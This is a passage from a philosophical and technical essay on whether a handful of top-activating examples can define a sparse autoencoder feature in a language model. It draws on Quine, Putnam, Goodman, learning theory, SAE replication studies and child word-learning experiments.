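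One could apply a version of Evans's test to a network by checking how a feature combines with others. Given "a brown rabbit with one white foot", the test would be whether the model goes on to treat the animal as white. After "two rabbits", it would be whether the model continues with "both of them" or with a number that would suit paws and ears. If later layers use this feature to count and describe whole animals, the simplest account of what they do is that the feature stands for whole animals. A Quinean could still reinterpret the later layers too, with the same drawback as before.

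A set of exemplars contains no evidence of this kind, since it shows one feature by itself. Exemplars don't show which job OpenAI's full-stop neuron has either, but that case is much easier to settle than the rabbit. The two possible jobs have different effects, and a researcher could look for them by changing the neuron's activation.

### Pointing at a gauge

"Ontological Relativity" also contains a distinction that fits exemplar sets better than its discussion of rabbits does. Quine calls an ostension direct when the word applies to something that includes the spot pointed at, as when someone points at a lawn and says "grass". It is deferred when someone points at one thing to indicate another. His example is a driver who points at the gauge to show someone that there is petrol in the tank. The gesture works because both people know that the needle's position depends on the fuel level.

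The same gesture may be direct ostension for one word and deferred ostension for another. Someone who points at grass to explain the adjective "green" is using direct ostension, because the grass is green. If she points at it to explain "green" as the name of a colour, an abstract thing that isn't on the lawn, her ostension is deferred. Quine says the same about pointing at a Greek inscription to explain the name of the letter alpha.

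Showing a set of examples can also be direct or deferred ostension. When a researcher shows five texts to explain the phrase "activates feature 4,017", her ostension is direct, since each text does activate it. When she shows them to explain what feature 4,017 *is*, she is pointing at texts to indicate something inside the network, which is deferred ostension. People who propose defining features by examples usually mean to do both. The distinction matters because either can succeed without the other. A reader may learn to sort texts perfectly, as people learn to use "green", and still not know what sort of thing the feature is.

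Deferred ostension also depends on a known link between the thing shown and the thing meant. A passenger who had never seen a fuel gauge might think the needle shows speed. Even if he knew something about cars, he could think the driver meant the fuel, the float in the tank, or the fact that the gauge is now working. For features, the link is the computation that turns a text into an activation, and it involves several things inside the network. The same five snippets could indicate an SAE feature, a neuron that is usually active along with it, or a similar feature one layer later. Showing more snippets won't distinguish these if they are active on the same texts.

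In practice, the display lists the model, the layer, the SAE and the feature's number in the SAE's dictionary, which together identify the component completely. Quine's essay on the river notes that saying "This is square" while pointing at several squares leaves open whether all the pointings indicate one thing, while saying "This is the Cayster" several times implies that they do. The feature's number has the same role as the river's name, because it lets the reader know that five unrelated texts are evidence about a single component.

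### "The same kind as this"

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam thought that a sample could do more than Quine allowed. On their view, a person can use a sample to fix exactly what a word applies to, even if nobody yet knows what the sample is made of. Kripke argued in the lectures behind *Naming and Necessity*, which he gave in 1970, that people could fix the meaning of "gold" by pointing at some pieces and deciding to use the word for the substance of which almost all of them consist. The "almost" allows for a lump of fool's gold in the heap. Putnam gave a similar account of "water" in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), which comes to roughly this:

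x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as *this*

where "this" picks out a sample of the stuff around us. Chemists, not speakers, find out what being the same liquid consists in.

Putnam argues that the hidden structure of a sample determines what a word applies to, whatever the speaker can recognise. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviates to XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and typical speakers on both had the same thoughts about what they called "water". Putnam holds that the word nevertheless applied to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because the samples differed.

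This seems promising for features, because it suggests that a researcher could define one as whatever component is active on these texts and let the network determine the rest. The extension would then not depend on the reader's similarity space. If the feature turned out not to respond to the Spanish word "sandía", the definition would still have been correct, just as "water" applied to H₂O before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Unlike a chemist in 1750, the researcher doesn't have to wait for a science of hidden structure, since she can read off the direction and the formula today.

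The account also helps with polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to academic citations and Korean text. Putnam discusses jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look and feel alike. The neuron is the opposite case, because its examples look nothing alike but one component is active on all of them. Putnam's formula gives these examples a common extension, although a person who relied on looks would conclude that they had none. Knowing that they share an extension doesn't help her predict the next example.

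Kripke and Putnam offer a theory of what a word applies to. A speaker in 1750 could mean H₂O by "water" and be unable to tell it from XYZ. In the same way, a reader could use five snippets to refer to a feature and still be wrong about half of all new inputs. If the examples are meant to help her judge new inputs, fixing the reference helps her very little.

There is also an objection to the theory itself, the "qua problem", which Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discuss in *Language and Reality* (1987). Any sample belongs to many kinds at once. The animal in front of the person who first uses the word "tiger" is a tiger, but it is also a cat, a mammal and a vertebrate. "The same kind as this" does not settle which kind she means, because the animal shares a hidden structure with the other members of each kind. This is Wittgenstein's problem of aspects, applied to hidden structure. Something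 must make it true that she is naming the animal *qua* tiger, or as a tiger. Devitt and Sterelny conclude that she needs some descriptive thought about the sort of kind she has in mind, which brings back part of what the theory was meant to avoid.

In a network, we can measure the qua problem by counting the features active on a sample. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists eight SAEs for the small version of GPT-2 that average between 35 and 44 active features at once. Each occurrence of the word "watermelon" would therefore activate a few dozen features, so "the feature that is active on these" doesn't identify a single feature until we compare several snippets and rule out the features that are active on only some of them. But suppose the SAE has one feature for watermelons and another for fruit in general, and every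 text that activates the first also activates the second. Then no number of watermelon snippets will rule out the fruit feature. Ruling it out requires a further instruction, such as "the narrowest feature active on all of these", which is a description.

A researcher working with only one SAE can avoid the question of what a sample refers to by giving the feature's number. Putnam's speakers had the sample first and found the structure later, whereas the program had the feature first and used it to search for samples. The researcher has to rely on "the same as this" only when she wants to find the feature again in another SAE, where the same number refers to a different feature.

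### One model, several dictionaries

The usual test for sameness compares the features' directions by their cosine similarity:

cos(**d**, **d**′) = (**d** · **d**′) / (‖**d**‖ ‖**d**′‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Leask and colleagues treat a feature as having a counterpart in another SAE if this value reaches 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Google's Gemma 2 2B, and say they based both cut-offs on exploratory analysis. So although the structure can be inspected, someone still has to decide how similar two features must be to count as the same, and the answer may differ from model to model.

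Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique and complete and whose members can't be divided further. They first added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones, using SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features. If an added feature improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the model's internal state, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already contained that information and now has it twice.

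A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure". The closest features in an SAE with 768 features had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs that activated the "make sure" feature, the smaller SAE's error was 0.589 higher than usual, compared with 0.293 for the larger one. So small SAEs leave some features out. If a researcher showed people texts containing "make sure" and asked them to think of the feature these activate, the texts would pick out a feature in the larger SAE but no particular feature in the smaller one.

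Larger dictionaries have their own problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. Training penalises the SAE for using many features at once, so it favours the nine, although the six are arguably the real ingredients.

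To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second, smaller SAE on the directions of the first. It expressed each of 49,152 features as a sum of about four parts from a dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system had a part for Californian cities. GPT-4o-mini, given descriptions of a feature's parts, picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions.

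Many of these parts closely resembled features of SAEs with a similar number of features that were trained directly on the model. Five sentences about Einstein could thus pick out a single feature in a large SAE and several broader ones in a small SAE, and neither answer would be wrong about the model. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task, but concede that their method can't determine which size that is. They examined only two models and no very large SAEs.

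SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by incoming weights and once by outgoing weights. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in no other run.

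Features that recur in more training runs tend to get better-scoring labels, but Paulo and Belrose also found clear features that did not recur. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in the detection test. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A reader might learn to project perfectly from the first feature's exemplars, but she would be learning about a feature of one SAE that she would not have found in the other.

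Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature in one SAE had a similar feature in the other 95. The average was about 75%, well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these SAEs had smaller dictionaries (16,384 features), and Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

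Stable and unstable features get different kinds of labels. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group from its label alone in 88% of cases. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that switching off unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when they switched off four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that the 50 most damaging features rarely had a match in another run. The findings can both be true, because Gerasimov and colleagues sampled features at random, while Delisle and Tan looked only at the most damaging ones. But a feature's importance may not guarantee that it will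 recur.

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features were random noise. Although the individual directions changed from run to run, together they filled much the same region of the space of possible states. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has learned the directions **u** and **v**, and another has learned **u** + **v** and **u** − **v**. Both can describe the same state with two active features:

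3**u** + **v** = 2(**u** + **v**) + 1(**u** − **v**)

SAEs from independent runs find the same plane containing the state, but they divide it into features differently. This is close to Quine's remark about rabbits. The plane is like sepia or water, while the features are like individual rabbits, because where one feature leaves off and the next begins differs between runs.

Quine's puzzle is hard to resolve because rabbits and rabbit parts are always present together, whereas features that divide a region differently are active on different inputs. The state **u** by itself activates one feature of the first SAE and both features of the second. Examples can therefore show how two dictionaries differ, but not which one is right. Quine doubted that such a question about a set of concepts has an answer, and proposed judging concepts by how well they serve communication and prediction. Paulo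 and Belrose take a similar view of SAEs, which they regard as useful ways of dividing up a model's states, not as lists of the features it "truly" uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial remedy for someone who wants to show exemplars. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the model's states almost as well as an ordinary SAE. The exemplars for one of its features would usually point to something that also appeared in other runs, at least among SAEs of the same size.

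## What a finite set of examples can fix: results from learning theory

Once a display gives the SAE and the feature's number, which identify the component, the examples only have to help a reader predict which other inputs activate it. Wittgenstein and Quine argued that examples can't do this alone. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how to infer a rule from cases, describes more exactly how much examples can establish and what the reader has to add.

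### Counting the extensions that still fit

Suppose a network could receive only 20 different inputs. A feature's extension would then be some subset of those 20, and there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. Now a reader learns of five positives, meaning inputs that activate the feature. She can discard every subset that lacks one of them. Each of the other 15 inputs may still be in or out, so the number of extensions that fit is

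2²⁰⁻⁵ = 2¹⁵ = 32,768

A sixth positive example would cut this to 16,384, but it wouldn't help her with the next input. For any input she hasn't seen, exactly half of the remaining extensions include it, because each extension that does has a twin that differs only in leaving that input out. The split stays even however many examples she sees, positive or negative. After 19 of the 20, two extensions remain, and only one includes the last input. So a reader who gives all extensions equal weight learns nothing from the examples about inputs she hasn't seen.

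Knowing how an SAE works can rule out some extensions when the network's states have few dimensions, but usually not when they have hundreds. The SAE's formula is a weighted sum with a cut-off, so a flat boundary separates the states that activate a feature from those that don't. If each state had only two numbers, the boundary would be a straight line, and no straight line can separate two diagonally opposite corners of a square from the other two. The states in Bricken and colleagues' small model have 512 numbers each, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can divide 20 points in every possible way unless the points lie in some special arrangement, so all 32,768 extensions remain possible. A particular SAE has only a few thousand features, so most of these extensions will match none of them. But finding out which ones do requires running the inputs through the network, which would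 show the reader directly which inputs activate the feature.

### Green and grue

Examples therefore help a reader only if she already prefers some extensions to others. Goodman reached this conclusion without counting, by inventing a colour word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines the word relative to some future time t, in roughly this way:

x is grue if and only if someone examines x before t and it is green, or nobody examines x before t and it is blue.

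Call something grue if it is first examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. If every emerald examined so far was green, then every one was also grue. Each further green emerald examined before t will support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two claims conflict about any emerald first examined after t, which should be green under the first claim and blue under the second. One can define as many words like "grue" as one likes by changing t or the second colour.

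The form of a definition can't show which word is suitable for prediction, so we can't reject "grue" merely because its definition mentions a time. Goodman shows this with a companion word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", and would think that our word changes its meaning at t.

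Goodman's own solution is entrenchment. People have used "green", and other words with the same extension, in many past predictions, and they have hardly ever used "grue". When two claims fit the evidence equally well, Goodman favors the one whose word is better entrenched. This rule describes which predictions we make, and Goodman thought it was a mistake to demand a further guarantee that they will come true.

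This answer is less reassuring for features than for emeralds. Our entrenched words have long worked well for stones and animals, but we have applied them to the insides of neural networks for a much shorter time. Bricken and colleagues' polysemantic neuron, which responds to English dialogue among other things, is much like grue. Someone who tested it only on English novels could collect many examples that all fit "dialogue", and another thousand pages of fiction would not reveal the mistake.

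Goodman's problem also arises with less contrived words. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men there are, even though the evidence has the same form. All five watermelon snippets are summery, and whether a reader takes this as evidence that the feature's other snippets are summery too depends on what she already believes about features.

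### An endless supply of positive examples

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about learners who receive positive examples forever. He treated a language as a set of strings, so his languages correspond to extensions. The learner sees members of the set one at a time, in any order, and every member eventually appears. After each one, she guesses which set it is. She succeeds if she eventually guesses correctly and never changes her guess again, even if she can't tell that she has reached that point.

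The theorem applies to any class of candidate sets that contains an infinite chain L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …, where each set is strictly larger than the one before, and also contains their union, L∞. No learner can succeed on every member of such a class from positive examples alone.

The Wikipedia article *Language identification in the limit* outlines the proof, which constructs, for any given learner, a sequence of examples on which it fails. The learner sees members of L₁ until it guesses L₁, which it must eventually do, or it would fail when L₁ is the true set. It then sees members of L₂ until it guesses L₂, and so on. If the examples are chosen carefully, the whole sequence covers L∞, so the learner should settle on L∞, but it keeps changing its guess. A learner that guessed L∞ early would avoid this problem but fail if the true set were L₅, because every example would also belong to L∞ and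 none would show that the guess was wrong.

Negative examples remove the difficulty. A learner can guess L∞ until the first negative arrives, then guess the largest set in the chain that excludes all the negatives so far.

Cognitive scientists have often applied the theorem to children, who learn to speak with little explicit correction. As Johnson (2004) describes the argument, a child who gets no negative information must have something else that keeps her from settling on a language larger than the real one, and the most plausible candidate is an innate ability specific to language. He adds that views differ about exactly what the theorem shows.

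This result doesn't strictly apply to texts of limited length. There are only finitely many fragments of 64 tokens, so no chain of extensions can go on forever. A reader who always guessed "exactly the texts I have seen" would eventually be right, but there are so many possible fragments that this may never happen in practice.

A reader can still guess too large a set. Suppose she considers only three extensions, each inside the next: texts about watermelon, texts about fruit and texts about food. If she guesses "food" and the truth is "watermelon", no positive example will correct her. If she instead guesses the smallest extension that fits the examples so far, she will start with "watermelon", switch to "fruit" when she sees a text about pears, and switch to "food" when she sees one about soup. Theorists of language learning call this cautious strategy the subset principle. It works for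 Gold's learner because every member of the set eventually appears. A reader who has only the five strongest examples may never see a text about pears, so she may stay with "watermelon" even if the truth is "fruit".

In 1980, Dana Angluin gave a condition for learning a set from positive examples. It involves what she called a tell-tale, a finite set of examples from the true set that no smaller candidate set fully contains. For the three extensions here (watermelon, fruit and food), five watermelons are a tell-tale only for watermelon, a watermelon and a pear are one for fruit, and a watermelon and a soup are one for food.

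### Examples that a teacher chooses

A helpful teacher would make sure the pear appeared. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how many examples such a teacher needs. She knows the concept and chooses inputs to show, each with its correct label, positive or negative. Her list has to fit this concept and no other in the class of candidates. The teaching dimension of a class C is the number of examples that its hardest concept requires:

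td(C) = max over concepts c in C of (length of the shortest list that fits only c)

The list of examples must work for any learner who chooses only concepts that fit the labels. This excludes private codes, such as an agreement that showing the seventh input means "concept number seven".

The five readings of the watermelon snippets form a small class with a teaching dimension of 2, because no reading takes more than two texts to single out. Suppose the feature is for fruit in general. It activates on the text about peeling a pear by the fire in January, which leaves only "fruit in general" and "food". It doesn't activate on the text about lentil soup, which rules out "food". "Watermelon under any name" also takes two texts (the Spanish slice as a positive example and the pear as a negative one), and the other three readings take one each.

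Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest list is computationally hard in general. A simple method that repeatedly chooses the input that removes the most remaining candidates often comes reasonably close. Here it would choose the pear first, because that removes three candidates.

Thresholds on a line are just as easy to teach. Take an invented feature whose inputs are the years 1900 to 1999 and which is active from some year onwards. If the reader knows this much, the teacher can show her that "1984" is active and "1983" is inactive, and she can work out the other 98 years. Wherever the threshold lies, the teacher needs at most one such adjacent pair. Positive examples alone wouldn't be enough, because a feature that is active on every year from 1984 to 1999 might also be active on 1983.

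*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares teaching with other ways of learning a threshold. After n random labelled examples, the learner's error is around 1/n. If she chooses the questions and each one halves the stretch where the threshold could lie, her error after n questions is around 1/2ⁿ. Reaching an error of 1% would take her about 100 random examples or 7 questions, while a teacher needs only two examples.

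The unrestricted class contains every subset of the 20 inputs. If the teacher leaves out any input, two concepts still fit, one that includes it and one that doesn't. She therefore has to label all 20, so the teaching dimension is 20, the highest possible for a class on 20 inputs. Choosing examples carefully doesn't reduce the number needed when the reader rules out no concepts in advance.

A much smaller class can be equally hard. Goldman and Kearns describe one that has only 21 concepts for 20 inputs: "active on all" and, for each input, "active on all except this one". To teach "active on all", the teacher has to show all 20 inputs, because each example rules out only one other concept. To teach any of the others, she only has to show the exception. Similarly, one Arabic text on which a feature is inactive refutes the claim that the feature responds to all Arabic text, but no short list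 of examples can establish it.

Some of this difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer. A reader who guessed "active on all" in this class would be wrong about at most one input. Goldman and Kearns suggest a variation in which the teacher only has to rule out concepts that are not close to the right one. This standard is fairer for someone who wants to predict most of a feature's activations, and the teaching dimension overstates how many examples she needs.

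Their other results show what a good list of examples contains. Suppose a reader knows that a feature requires some combination of properties, but not which ones. If it requires r properties and others don't matter, the teacher needs r + 1 examples. One is a positive with only the required properties. The rest are near misses, inputs that closely resemble a positive but do not activate the feature. Each lacks exactly one required property. Paulo and Belrose's feature for units of measurement seems to need a number and a unit. If so, three examples would be enough to teach it, with "10 days" as the positive and "days" and "10" as the negatives.

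For graded properties, the negatives multiply. If a feature in an image model were active only when the size and brightness of a patch both fell within certain ranges, its extension would be a rectangle on a chart of the two. Two opposite corners as positives show that the rectangle is at least this large. Four negatives, one just outside each side, show that it is no larger. With d such properties, the number of examples is

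td = 2 + 2d

For ten properties, that makes 22 examples, 20 of them negative. All 20 are needed, because a negative example just outside one side doesn't stop a reader from extending another side. Finding out how much negative examples help people in practice requires experiments.

Even a teacher who can choose any examples may need too many. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, considers formulas that combine properties with "and" and "or" but never use "not". Some formulas of moderate length need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of properties. OpenAI worried that some neurons might have no short description, whereas these formulas have short descriptions that no manageable list of examples could replace, at least for a reader who has no preference among the formulas.

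Later models of teaching make more generous assumptions about the learner, and *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists explainable AI among the fields where researchers have applied such work. But all of these models assume a teacher who knows the concept and wants to convey it, and a program that picks the strongest texts is not such a teacher. The usual display also contains no negative examples.

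### The size principle

People often infer a narrow meaning from a few positive examples, without seeing negative examples or every member of the category. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain how this can be rational. If a learner hears one Dalmatian called a "fep", an invented word, it could mean Dalmatians or dogs. After three more examples, all Dalmatians, it probably means Dalmatians. "Dogs" still fits every example, but if the word meant dogs, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all four to be Dalmatians.

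To measure the coincidence, assume that each example is a random draw from the true extension. If the extension has s members, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/s. For n independent draws, the chance is (1/s)ⁿ. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, which is the weight the reader gave the hypothesis h before she saw any examples:

weight of h after n examples ∝ prior of h × (1/s)ⁿ

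provided that h includes all the examples. If it leaves one out, its weight is zero. Each random example thus multiplies the weight of a surviving hypothesis by 1/s, which favours small extensions, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle and regard it as a softer, statistical version of the subset principle.

Suppose there are 100 texts about watermelon, 1,000 about fruit (including those 100) and 10,000 about food (including all of these). A reader gives the three hypotheses equal priors and then sees random examples, all about watermelon. After one example, the weights are 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, a ratio of 100 : 10 : 1. After three, each of these numbers is cubed, and the ratio is 1,000,000 : 1,000 : 1. Dividing by the totals gives the probabilities:

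| | Before any examples | After one | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is for watermelon | 33.3% | 90.1% | 99.9% |
| The feature is for fruit | 33.3% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| The feature is for food | 33.3% | 0.9% | 0.0001% |
| A text about pears activates it | 66.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

The last row adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses that include pears, which is how this theory turns beliefs about extensions into a projection. If the second example had been a pear, the probability of "watermelon" would have dropped to zero, and the odds for "fruit" over "food" would have been 100 to 1. The reader projects more widely from varied examples than from similar ones.

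What the learner infers depends heavily on the priors, which give all the weight to three hypotheses and none to any other. Xu and Tenenbaum consider a learner who instead gives equal priors to every subset. Her single best hypothesis always contains only the examples, so it doesn't generalise. She also has no reason to treat a pear differently from a kite, since the subsets that include one exactly mirror those that include the other. In this theory, Quine's similarity space and Goodman's entrenchment enter through the prior.

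The other requirement is random sampling. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* contrasts two ways a learner might be shown three blue circles called "wug". If a teacher who knows the word chose all three, the absence of red circles suggests that red circles aren't wugs. If the teacher chose one and a child who didn't know the word picked the other two, the absence of red circles reflects only the child's choices. Psychologists call the first case strong sampling and the second weak sampling. Under weak sampling, an example rules out the hypotheses that don't fit it but doesn't change the relative odds of the rest.

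People seem to notice this difference, though not reliably. Lewis and Frank reproduced Xu and Tenenbaum's finding that learners generalise more narrowly from a knowledgeable teacher's examples, but found a smaller effect. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when he made random sampling explicit, but still not consistently.

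### The five strongest examples are not a random five

A program that shows the strongest examples doesn't draw them at random from the extension. Two invented features show how much this matters. They respond to the same 10,000 texts about food as follows:

| Texts | How many | Activation of a narrow watermelon feature | Activation of a broad food feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermelon | 100 | about 9 | about 9 |
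| Other fruit | 900 | 0 | about 6 |
| Other food | 9,000 | 0 | about 3 |

The five strongest texts are about watermelon for both features. A reader who took them for random draws would apply the size principle and favour the narrow feature by 100⁵ to 1, or ten billion to one. But the program was certain to show five watermelon texts in either case, so the correct ratio is

P(five watermelon texts | narrow feature) / P(five watermelon texts | broad feature) = 1 / 1 = 1

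and the odds stay where they were. Showing more of the strongest texts would make the mistaken reader even more confident, but it wouldn't give her any evidence until she reached the 101st, where the broad feature moves on to other fruit and the narrow one has nothing left to show.

If a feature's five strongest texts are all about watermelon, the reader learns which food is involved but not how broad the feature is. A broad food feature could have been strongest on bread or soup instead, but a narrow feature could also have been for bread or soup. Suppose the texts divide evenly into 100 kinds of food, and the reader thinks it equally likely that the feature is narrow, responding to one unknown kind, or broad, responding to all of them but most strongly to one unknown kind. The chance that the five strongest texts are all about watermelon is then 1/100 in both cases. She could have learned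 both the food and the breadth from five random draws from the feature's extension. The chance that all five would be about watermelon is 1/100 for a narrow feature and 1/100⁵ for a broad one, so that result would favour the narrow feature by a hundred million to one.

This argument assumes that how strongly a broad feature activates depends on the subject of the text. If a food feature responded about equally to all food, with small accidental differences, the five texts that activated it most would be close to a random sample, and the size principle would be roughly right. Real features probably differ in this respect. The strength of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature clearly depended on the subject, since Arabic script was far more common among strong activations than weak ones.

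The five texts do support a narrow conclusion about strong activations. At a threshold of 7, the two invented features have the same extension, the 100 watermelon texts, and "watermelon" describes it correctly. The reader is wrong only if she applies the same description at a threshold of zero, where the broad feature's extension is a hundred times larger.

If we drew one text at random from everything that activates the broad feature, it would be about something other than watermelon 99 times in 100. One random example would therefore usually show that the feature covers more than watermelon, which a hundred of the strongest examples would not show. But at a threshold of zero, many random examples will be weak activations, and for a feature like the Arabic one, these include a good deal of text that isn't Arabic. A reader who sees the random examples without their activation values might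 not recognise the pattern at all.

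## Experiments in which people learn a concept from examples

Learning theory describes what a reader should conclude from examples, given certain expectations. Psychologists have measured what people actually conclude, mostly by teaching them invented words. Even two-year-olds learn words by ostension, when adults point at things and name them. The experiments help explain why this works, and what a person may lack when she tries to learn a network's feature the same way.

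### The same toy for a child and a dog

In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones taught young children the word "dax" from a single example. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the procedure. The experimenter put a blue, wooden, U-shaped toy about two inches across on a table and told a three-year-old, "This is a dax." She then brought out seven toys that differed from the first in size, material or shape. She either asked about each one, "Is this a dax?", or held up two and asked which was a dax.

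The children accepted any roughly U-shaped toy as a dax, whatever its size or material. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, two-year-olds and adults did the same. One blue wooden toy fits "blue things" and "small wooden things" as well as it fits "U-shaped things", so the preference for shape, which psychologists call the shape bias, must come from the learner.

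*How children generalize novel nouns* (2024) notes that most researchers accept the shape bias but disagree about its cause. One theory is that children acquire the bias by learning nouns. English words like "cup" mostly group things by shape, so a child who has learned many of them comes to look at shape when she hears a new one. Children who know more such nouns have a stronger bias, which fits this theory. The rival theory is that children believe shape shows what kind of thing an object is, whether or not anyone names it. In *How specific is the shape bias*, three-year-olds chose by shape both when they heard a new name and when the experimenter only asked for an object of the same kind.

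The preference depends on how the request is worded, though. Children don't show it when an experimenter asks them to pick another toy that "goes with" the first. People who read an exemplar set also get a request, even if only "work out what these share", and a different request might lead them to find a different resemblance.

Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, taught the word "dax" to Gable, a five-year-old border collie. Gable supposedly knew the names of 54 objects, and he fetched 43 of them correctly. Once he had learned which toy was the dax, they showed him ten pairs of toys and asked him to fetch the dax from each. He chose by size all ten times. They then taught him "gnark" with a larger, L-shaped object, and he extended that word to other objects of the same size, so he wasn't simply choosing small toys.

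The experimenters later left the dax with Gable for 39 days. When they came back, he picked it out from his other toys six times out of six, but he now extended the word to toys with the same texture. Scientific American suggests that dogs learn about objects with their mouths, which would make size and texture more noticeable to them than shape.

This evidence comes from only one dog, but Gable knew which toy his teachers meant and extended the word quite consistently. He applied it to different things than the children did because he judged similarity differently when given the same kind of example. Similarly, a person who looks at a feature's exemplars could identify every one correctly and have a clear, consistent idea of what they share, and the network could still group inputs in another way.

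Children also seem to have a practical answer to Quine's question about rabbit parts. Xu and Tenenbaum cite a 1988 study in which three-year-olds took a new word to name a whole object rather than a noticeable part of it. They also describe an experiment in which an adult pointed out a blue tray and an olive-green one and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many children worked out that "chromium" was the colour, and about half still remembered what the word referred to five weeks later. Besides pointing, the adult had given them a contrasting tray and a colour word they already knew, neither of which a list of positive examples would provide.

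Psychologists usually judge success in these tasks by whether the learner agrees with other people. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, for example, count a child as "knowing" how to extend a new noun if the child applies it much as adults do. Agreement with other people is a sensible test for learning a noun but not for learning a network's feature.

### One Dalmatian or three

The shape bias helps a child decide which kind of similarity matters, but not how broad a category is. A new word applied to a Dalmatian could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Xu and Tenenbaum tested how people choose among these meanings and whether the number of examples affects their choice.

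In the first experiment, 22 students helped a puppet called Mr Frog, who spoke another language, find the objects he wanted. On some trials he showed them one "fep", such as a Dalmatian. On others he showed them three, which could be three Dalmatians, three different kinds of dog, or a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig. The students then looked at 24 photographs and clicked on all the other feps. For the Dalmatian, the photographs included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals and 16 vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used a green pepper or a yellow truck in the same way.

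Xu and Tenenbaum then ran two experiments with real toys, each with 36 three- and four-year-olds. In the first, the children had to choose freely among 24 toys, and many of them picked only a few. In the second, the experimenter held up ten toys one at a time and asked about each. She also used terriers instead of Dalmatians, since some children had found the Dalmatians unusually interesting. The table gives the results for the students and for this second group of children, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles:

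| Examples of a "fep" | Students who included other dogs | Students who included other animals | Children who included other dogs | Children who included other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

(The percentages are shares of the available toys or photographs that people chose, and "dogs" also stands for peppers and trucks.)

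Three nearly identical examples made adults and children much more cautious about extending a new word than one example did, as the size principle predicts. Varied examples made them extend it further. In the second experiment with children, the experimenter named a single toy three times, so that children with one example heard the word as often as those with three. The children with one example still extended the word more widely. Repetition therefore doesn't explain why children gave a word like "fep" a narrower meaning after seeing three dogs of one breed.

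These results show that people can learn a good deal from very few examples, but the learning depends on categories they already had. To predict the students' choices, Xu and Tenenbaum needed a list of the categories that the students might consider. They asked each student to rate the similarity of 403 pairs of objects from 1 to 9, averaged the ratings, and grouped the objects that people found most alike. The theory explains how people choose among such groups, but the groups themselves come from people's ratings. In this case they were also the groups the experimenters had in mind. Students chose an object from a different broad category, such as a vegetable or vehicle as the match for an animal, less than 0.1% of the time.

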